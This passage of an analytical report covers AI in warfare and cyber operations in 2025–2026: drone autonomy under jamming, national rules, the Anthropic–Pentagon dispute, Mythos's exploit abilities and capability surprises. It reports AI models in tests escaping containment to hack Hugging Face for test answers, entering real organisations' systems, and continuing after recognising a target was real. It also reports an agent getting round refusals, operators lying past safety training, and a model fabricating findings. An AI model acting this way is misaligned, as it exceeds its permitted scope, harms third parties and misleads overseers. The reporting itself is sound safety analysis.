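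2. Classification: neural networks trained on battlefield images sort the objects into types, such as tanks, artillery or infantry. The training set contains 5 million labelled frames.
3. Selection: an operator decides which object to attack.
4. Approval: the operator, or a commander, gives permission to strike.
5. Attack: a pilot flies an armed drone towards the tank and locks it onto the target. The drone then steers itself, even if it loses contact with the pilot.

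Machines detect and classify targets and steer the weapon, while people select targets and approve attacks. The 70 percent figure leaves out false alarms, which matter just as much to anyone near the target. The software also influences the operator, who is more likely to attack a vehicle that the system has marked as a tank.

In standard American terminology, a human is still "in the loop" here, as with a guided missile. That becomes less clear if the drone loses sight of the tank in smoke and locks onto another vehicle, because the machine has then selected the target itself. Nobody can call off the attack once the radio link is gone.

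### Why jamming rewards autonomy

A pilot needs a radio link to see through the drone's camera and to send commands. A jammer drowns out that link with noise on the same frequencies. Because radio signals weaken with the square of distance, the jammer's advantage grows as the drone gets closer to it. If the drone is 10 kilometres from the pilot and 500 metres from an equally powerful jammer beside the target, then in open air the noise reaches the drone (10,000 / 500)², or 400, times more strongly than the pilot's signal. At 100 metres from the jammer, the noise is 10,000 times stronger.

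The pilot is most likely to lose control of the drone just before impact. Ukraine minimises human involvement in the last 500 metres, according to Forces News. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in 18 seconds, and a camera and a small computer can hold a lock on the target for that long without a radio link. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away. Mex told Reuters there was "absolutely no way" to reach it without the extra guidance, according to The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*.

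Jamming also disrupts satellite navigation. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones work out where they are by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies build autonomy as add-on modules for many kinds of drones and gun turrets, and train small AI models that run on inexpensive chips and can be retrained quickly.

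None of this requires a drone to choose its own target. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the cable limits their range. If the pilot sees the target before the link fails, the drone only has to keep tracking it. The pressure to let drones choose targets is stronger farther behind the front, where a drone may lose contact before anyone has seen a target. It can then either fly to fixed coordinates, which is useless against a moving truck, or search for a target itself. The spread of AI targeting to longer-range drones is therefore significant. Trench Art reports that it spread among short-range drones in 2025 and in 2026 reached the fixed-wing drones that strike deeper.

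### How much autonomy is confirmed

The largest figure for one system is for the Hornet, an American-made loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target and destroys itself on impact). *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres, and its optical system can detect, track and attack targets by itself. The source did not explain how often an operator had picked the target first, so it is unclear how many of the AI-guided strikes, if any, were autonomous.

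A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly autonomously. The source was describing pre-programmed routes, so the statement does not confirm that the drones choose their own targets.

Air defence suits full autonomy better, because there are few civilians in the sky and the targets are fast, but even there AI was used on a small scale at first. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had used AI to guide the final approach in dozens of strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since the previous November. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (November 2025), deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said that fully autonomous interceptors did not exist yet, though Ukraine had "partly implemented" the technology in some devices. A manufacturer in the same article predicted that there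 could be thousands by the end of 2026.

The clearest evidence that drones can detect and strike targets autonomously comes from Ukrainian government trials. OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident database, describes trials against moving ground targets in which systems from six of the seven companies passed. The organisers recommended buying them. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself. This is an enemy's assessment, although it rested partly on captured hardware.

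AI-assisted strikes now appear to be routine, and both armies probably have some weapons that can attack autonomously. How often these weapons have done so in combat is unknown, because video of the last few seconds of a strike looks the same whether a person or a program picked the target. Any relevant software records that survive belong to the army that launched the drone.

In the Middle East, AI has had its largest documented role earlier in the sequence, in finding and proposing targets. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants. American officials were more open about the 2026 war with Iran, boasting that AI was helping them choose targets, according to News Times' *Will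 Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many officers work in parallel and each may have had much longer per attack. Early in the war, American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. But a person approving a target from an outdated record can make the same error as a machine, so human approval protects civilians only if the reviewer has independent information and time to examine it.

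### American, Chinese and Russian rules

Of the three great powers, the United States has the most detailed public rules. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". To meet this standard, a weapon must work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. It must also give trained operators clear ways to switch its functions on and off.

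These conditions still allow a weapon to find and attack targets on its own. If the senior officials had approved the system, a commander could send drones into a defined area for an hour to destroy any tanks they find, with no further human decision. Some supervised weapons do not need this approval, such as those that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming missiles, but they may attack only objects, not people.

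The directive requires an approved weapon to go through the senior review again if its algorithms or intended targets come to differ substantially from what officials reviewed. Ukrainian companies retrain their models as the battlefield changes. An American unit that wanted to do the same might repeatedly have to ask whether its latest update had changed the weapon enough to require another review.

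A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this. When the Pentagon was preparing the 2023 version, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The Pentagon also told DefenseScoop (2023) that it would not comment on any particular weapon, so outsiders cannot see how strictly officials apply the review.

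The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive, but no replacement seems to have appeared publicly by early December. Democratic senator Ruben Gallego worried that haste would weaken testing and lead to friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

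Military doctrine may be moving ahead of the directive. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of Western reporting, describes a revised American targeting manual. Under current rules humans initiate actions, but the manual describes a possible shift to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik has an obvious interest in the story, and the manual apparently doesn't authorize the shift.

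China has published no comparable procedure for approving autonomous weapons. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese military writers have treated AI as central to the next stage of warfare. At the UN, Chinese diplomats favour human control but have defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the term covers almost nothing. At a military parade in 2025, China showed drones meant to fly autonomously alongside fighter jets, but the display revealed little about what their software can do and less about whether a pilot must approve each shot.

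Russia, which opposes new binding rules, has argued in papers to the UN expert group that autonomous weapons could reduce mistakes caused by an operator's fatigue or emotional state. It also has the same incentive as Ukraine to use them, because Ukrainian jammers cut Russian pilots' links to their drones.

In its memorandum, the White House accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without giving examples. The charge may be true, but it is hard to test because neither China nor Russia has published a standard as specific as Directive 3000.09 to compare their conduct against.

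### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified military networks, insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without human involvement. He accepted that such weapons might one day become critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

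The Pentagon did not accept the offer. In March it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Amodei said had never been applied to an American company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the case went to two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin's observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of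 Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

Anthropic had told that court in April that it had no "kill switch" and could not control its models once the Pentagon deployed them, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. This answers only part of the worry, because a model that the company cannot switch off remotely may still have been trained to refuse certain tasks, and could refuse at a bad moment. Testing before deployment would be the obvious way to check. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company had requested a rehearing. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to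 rehear the case.

The limit Anthropic sought in the dispute was stricter than American policy. Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon build fully autonomous weapons after review, and the administration would not allow a supplier to rule them out. The June memorandum made that refusal a general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

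The Pentagon and Anthropic mostly disagreed about who should set limits on Claude's use. Amodei himself thought that a private company could not settle such questions for long and that Congress should. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon was about to put Claude in charge of a weapon. The Pentagon dismissed Anthropic's two limits as red herrings, and in February Fortune (2026) reported Amodei saying that he knew of no user who had run into them. The drones in Ukraine run small, specialised models, and Amodei's statement praised partially autonomous weapons of that kind.

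### Whether autonomy makes war more likely

The most common worry is that fast-acting autonomous weapons will escalate a conflict by accident, and the evidence for this comes mostly from exercises. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame set in East Asia in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game cannot establish how real governments would behave. The fighting in Ukraine provides little evidence on the question, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war when their drones became more autonomous.

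Even rare errors could matter when opposing systems interact. If each encounter between two countries' patrol drones had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistaken shot, and there were 200 encounters a day, the chance of at least one mistaken shot in a month-long crisis would be 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45 percent. This assumes that errors are independent, but drones running the same software may fail together. Whether one shot leads to a battle depends on how the other side's machines respond, and neither military can safely test its software against its rival's.

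Mistakes of this sort have happened with older technology. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq misidentified two friendly aircraft as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen, although soldiers were supervising the batteries. The same error against a Chinese aircraft, unlike one between allies, might start a war. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) raised the possibility that an adversary could trick an American weapon into killing civilians or allied troops so that the host country would close its bases to the United States.

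Gallego also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it "easier for you to go to war". Cheap drones do lower the cost of fighting, and the mission statement of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", as Vincent reported. Armed drones have also spread quickly. The Australian Army Research Centre counts 118 countries that now have them, up from three in 2010, although its figure for 2024 is only "more than 40", so the counts may use different definitions. It also finds drones in 70 percent of recent armed conflicts, but this does not mean that the drones caused them, since armies that were going to fight anyway would buy them too.

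In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died, but Iran might not have fired at a crewed aircraft. Removing people can make governments more willing to shoot first and less willing to retaliate, and a single case cannot show which effect is larger.

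The White House memorandum says that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". There is decent evidence that AI can make strikes more precise. Mex's account suggests that guidance that keeps working under jamming helps drones hit the vehicles their pilots chose. Precision does not necessarily spare civilians, since a precise weapon can be aimed at a school, and its effect on civilian harm is hard to judge from a front line that most civilians have fled.

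Cheap autonomous weapons might deter an invasion by convincing the attacker that it would fail. Ukraine has used drones to hold off a larger army and inflict enormous losses on it. Forces News reports that drones kill or severely wound 35,000 Russians each month. But those drones did not deter the invasion, which began before Ukraine had them in such numbers, and the losses had not persuaded Russia to stop. The case for deterrence is stronger for short-range interceptors, which are of little use in an attack, than for a munition like the Hornet, which can strike 200 kilometres away.

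## How AI changed cyber operations, 2025 to 2026

Until late 2025, warnings about AI-run cyberattacks were based mostly on forecasts and laboratory tests. Over the next year, a spying campaign that used Claude became public, new models became far better at breaking into software, and some models entered outside systems during tests without anyone intending it. By December 2026, several governments were reporting more attacks by people using AI agents.

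### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude to break into other organisations' networks. It spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts, and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

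Human operators chose the targets. Claude surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses and, once inside, sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators stepped in at a few points, such as to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one example from the report, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. An operator who spent ten minutes on every four hours of the model's work could run 24 intrusions at once.

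Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This figure reflects the pace and volume of activity, so choosing a victim carries no more weight than a routine scan. In weapons policy terms, the human operators were still "in the loop" for the most important decisions.

Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group mostly used freely available hacking tools, so the campaign was new more in its speed and scale than in its technical skill.

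Some security researchers were unconvinced. Anthropic named no victims, did not explain why it held the Chinese state responsible, and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other defenders search their own systems and test the attribution. The company also sells AI for cyber defence, which its report recommends. But the report was also embarrassing for Anthropic, because the operators had got past Claude's safety training by lying about the purpose of the work. Anthropic could see the group's requests to Claude, so there is little reason to doubt that the campaign happened. The 80 to 90 percent figure and the link to Beijing depend much more on trusting the company.

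### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that Mythos, when directed by a user, could find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major operating system and web browser. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw to take control of a computer. Mythos produced 181 exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Autonomously Finds and Exploits Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mythos also found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

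Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos could also combine exploits into a complete attack, which had previously taken skilled people. This worried the company more than Mythos's ability to find flaws.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is the most useful outside test of the model. In the simpler exercises, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 percent of the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first survey to full control. The institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22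 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Mythos failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the institute tested a newer version a month later, which completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good at "The Last Ones", the newer one would still get a lead this large by luck nearly one time in five. Finishing "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

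These simulations were easier than real attacks in some ways. The institute gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

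Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and set up Project Glasswing to give selected organisations access for defensive work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among them. Anthropic wanted the makers of widely used software to fix their products before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. More than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched at the announcement.

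### Governments ask for access

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting on the day of the announcement. They wanted banks to prepare for Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). European officials worried about being left out. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that all relevant institutions should get the model, Bloomberg reported in *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). At the end of May, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that British banks had not yet worked out access. He wanted international cooperation because, he said, banks in different countries are "all so heavily interconnected", according to an article from the risk managers' association GARP (2026).

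Washington then showed how quickly it could withdraw access. On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order formally put allied banks in the same position as Chinese ones. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, Americans included, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

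China's exclusion predated this order and did not depend on it. Anthropic already barred companies in China and Russia from its commercial services, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-owned firms based abroad, as RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reported. At a closed-door Track II meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which relays a New York Times story. The White House reacted with alarm, although the request could have been meant to protect Chinese banks as easily as to obtain a weapon.

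Chinese institutions had defensive reasons to ask. On 16 June nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms met to discuss the financial risks of Mythos, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). By August, officials in Beijing feared that someone might use Mythos and other American models against China's economy, according to people familiar with the matter cited in OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*.

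China still benefits somewhat from Glasswing, because a repair to Linux or Windows protects anyone who installs it. But Glasswing doesn't review software that only Chinese companies make and use. Beijing also has no way to know whether an American agency is exploiting a flaw before the software's makers fix it. The Next Web noted before the September summit that the distrust is mutual, since Washington suspects Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones.

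### Models that entered outside systems during tests

The espionage campaign and Mythos raised the danger of people misusing AI. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a different problem. During an internal test of hacking skill, its models had left their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They took answers to the test from Hugging Face's live database. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests to measure the most they could do.

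OpenAI attributed the break-in to the models' narrow pursuit of a good test result. The behaviour was still unexpected, because OpenAI had asked the models to attack test systems, not another company. The models also used four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's security staff separately noticed unusual activity. Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese AI model running on its own computers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI deactivated the prototype and restricted access to it. OpenAI and two independent research firms published technical reports on 26 August, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed to questions that OpenAI had still not answered.

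The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic reviewed, Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, three in all. Such failures were rare, but a company that runs tests on this scale can expect some. The worst incident exposed passwords and several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a harmful program that Claude had written was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the first two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

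Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. Claude had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a connection open. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had broken out of a closed environment. Anthropic's defence is reasonable for most of what happened, but weaker for Claude Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, that model eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered whether the target was real and wrongly decided that it was not. A newer research model stopped once it found that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging, but acknowledged that three incidents were too few to show that newer models behave better.

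The most diplomatically awkward incident involved Australia, whose prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced in late September that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to Medicare's statistics service in June. OpenAI was evaluating its models' performance at the time, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). Albanese said the agent had got round repeated refusals, reached non-public files and written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's account mentions only aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The government and OpenAI both said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

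The OpenAI agent may not have broken into the Australian Medicare portal. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site, whose own code appears to have sent visitors to an area that needed no login. The files that Albanese described might have been charts that the site generated automatically. OpenAI admitted that its models "took actions we did not intend", but neither the company nor the government has released the agent's activity logs, which could show whether it broke in.

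Stronger evidence of misconduct comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that Martin cites. It found that the same group of agents had used real attack techniques on other websites in May and June, including an Australian government health institute's. The agents had been doing ordinary data collection, not a hacking test. OpenAI responded that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating.

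Although Australia is a close American ally, it responded with a task force and a parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI's warning had come 84 days after the event. If the same agent had turned up on a Chinese ministry's server, Beijing would have had more reason to suspect American intelligence and less reason to believe a late explanation from an American company. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September is for roughly this kind of warning.

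### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), was still predicting a rise, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

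Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, with either cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

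The British statements are more consistent than they look, because they describe different threats. At the start of November, officials were waiting for attackers to exploit the many flaws that AI had helped to uncover. Later that month, they reported that people were using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster. Reports of incidents also take time to reach an agency, so it could well have recognised the September rise only in November.

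Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October (about 52 a day), compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (fewer than 7 a day), according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total does not count these separately. A single weakness in a widely used product could also produce hundreds of reports at once. The figures are therefore good evidence that breaches increased, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

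On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. On 1 December the NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organisations to reassess their risk. Two models had just solved the AI Security Institute's hardest simulation, which contained no deliberately planted flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

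### How long restricting a model helps

Anthropic ended GTG-1002's use of Claude by banning its accounts. Nobody can ban a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers, and no company monitors its requests. The benefit of restricting a model like Mythos therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model matches it.

The research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), put the gap at six to seven months in October. This suggests that an open-weight model comparable to Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April, would appear around October or November. The estimate is for models in general, and Mythos could take longer to match because it is so far ahead of its predecessors. On this estimate, defenders would have about half a year, and many organisations take longer than that to replace vulnerable equipment.

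The autumn attacks should not be blamed on open models catching up with Mythos, because the rise began in September, slightly too early, and the NCSC found that the tools offered no capability that a typical attacker lacked. If attackers can succeed by exploiting old weaknesses, they need only a cheap model that does not refuse their requests.

### Whether AI favours defenders

Anthropic argues that AI can eventually help defenders more than attackers. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for the software's maker, who can fix them for every user at once. The maker can also run the model before release, when no attacker has seen the program. There is evidence for the first point. Horne said in November that major companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system,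 had patched more than a thousand in a month.

But a patch protects only those who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw in unpatched systems. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's agent that makes a mistake while repairing a hospital's network may shut down the hospital, whereas an attacker whose agent fails can usually try another target.

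Simple arithmetic supports both sides. Suppose a network has 100 exploitable flaws and its owners have a 95 percent chance of fixing each one. The chance that they fix all of them is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent, so an attacker can almost certainly find a way in. But if the attack takes 32 steps, like "The Last Ones", and the defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, the chance that they notice at least one is 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81 percent. Real flaws and steps are not independent, so neither figure is a forecast, but they show why an organisation that doesn't fix every flaw depends on watching its network.

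The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. Hugging Face was monitoring its systems and, with help from its own AI, stopped some of the most capable models in existence. Two of the companies whose systems Claude entered noticed nothing, although Claude used only basic techniques. For now, AI seems to favour attackers against the many organisations that neglect ordinary security. Well-staffed organisations and those with early access to the best models may have the advantage over attackers. This offers little reassurance to a government that cannot get such access, and China's exclusion from Mythos gives it a reason to doubt American assurances that the technology is mainly defensive.

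### What states that spy on each other can share

American and Chinese regulators had similar worries about Mythos and their banks within about ten weeks of each other. A criminal group with a capable open-weight model, or an agent that strays from a test, could attack either country. Reducing these dangers would not require Washington or Beijing to stop spying, so they are an easier subject for diplomacy than a ban on hacking.

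Neither government has shown any willingness to give up its own operations. In May 2026, Trump described hacking between the two countries as mutual. This was more candid than the usual exchange of accusations, but it made an American demand to end state hacking look less realistic. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals, which include spying for governments.

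State and non-state threats are hard to separate in practice. An agent's activity often doesn't show who is running it, and GTG-1002 mostly used tools that any criminal could download. Governments also hire private hackers. The UN norms of 2015 already imply a promise to help against criminals, but that promise depends on each government's willingness to pursue people it may want to hire.

An intelligence service can also lose some of its access by helping a rival against criminals. If American officials told Beijing about a flaw that criminals were exploiting, both Chinese banks and the Chinese army could fix it, and American spies who had been using the same flaw would lose their access. Both governments therefore have a reason to share warnings about particular attacks without revealing the underlying flaws.

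Accidents are the easiest subject for governments to discuss, since none of them gains from a test that goes wrong on someone else's network. But warning others about an accident can reveal secret capabilities. When OpenAI explained the Hugging Face intrusion, it revealed that it had an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and gave some idea of what that model could do. A company may accept this to repair its reputation, but a military laboratory that had lost control of a secret cyber agent would find it much harder to tell a rival.

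## Why sudden gains in AI capability became a security concern, 2025 to 2026

Governments act on what they think their rivals will soon be able to do, so a new AI capability can make rivals more dangerous to each other before anyone uses it. In January 2025 a Chinese model upset American assumptions about how far behind China was. By late 2026 American companies had much stronger models than the ones they had released, and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal was warning that AI could threaten human survival.

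### How surprise becomes dangerous

Political scientists' standard explanation for why a declining state might start a damaging war is the commitment problem, which James Fearon described in 1995. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that the speed of the change matters greatly. Suppose a government thinks it has a 50 percent chance of getting its way in a confrontation today, expects that chance to fall to 20 percent, and considers a conflict about as bad as losing 10 percentage points. If the decline takes ten years, the government loses only 3 points by waiting another year, so there is time to bargain. If a rival's breakthrough will bring the whole decline within a year, it loses 30 points by waiting, which it considers worse than fighting.

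A government that fears a rival's AI breakthrough might strike first, perhaps with a cyberattack on a data centre. It might also field its own system before testing it properly, which makes unexpected behaviour more likely. Both reactions depend on what officials believe, so a false report of a breakthrough could provoke them as easily as a true one.

A government that expects a breakthrough has reasons to hide it, since announcing it invites theft, imitation and sabotage. But if both sides know that the other would stay silent, neither can treat silence as evidence that no breakthrough is coming, and each has to prepare for more dangerous capabilities than it can observe.

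Sudden gains also undermine existing government limits. In October 2023 the Biden administration ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using the amount of computing as a stand-in for danger. A year later developers began to make large gains with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Part of that gain comes from computing done while the model runs, which a training threshold does not count. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. By a rough calculation from DeepSeek's published figures, training the model R1 was built on took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

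### The DeepSeek shock

R1 was an open-weight model, so anyone could check how good it was. A week after its release, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day. Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. Many people in Washington had assumed that export controls and much larger budgets would keep American companies comfortably ahead. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's underlying model cost about $5.6 million, using chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with the first American export limits. That figure excludes earlier research, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

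DeepSeek's R1 was a capability jump in the sense that matters to governments, because a Chinese company built a model this capable sooner than they had planned for, but it was not ahead of the trend for the best models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale. R1 scores 139.7 on it, and OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, scores 142.7. The trend line for the best models had passed R1's level in mid-November 2024, about ten weeks before R1's release. DeepSeek had also published the cost figure in December, a month before the markets reacted.

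Chinese companies have not caught up since. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, about five months after the trend line reached that level. The gap gives both governments grounds to hurry, because an official in Beijing could conclude that China is slipping, and one in Washington that five months is hardly a lead.

### How fast task length is growing

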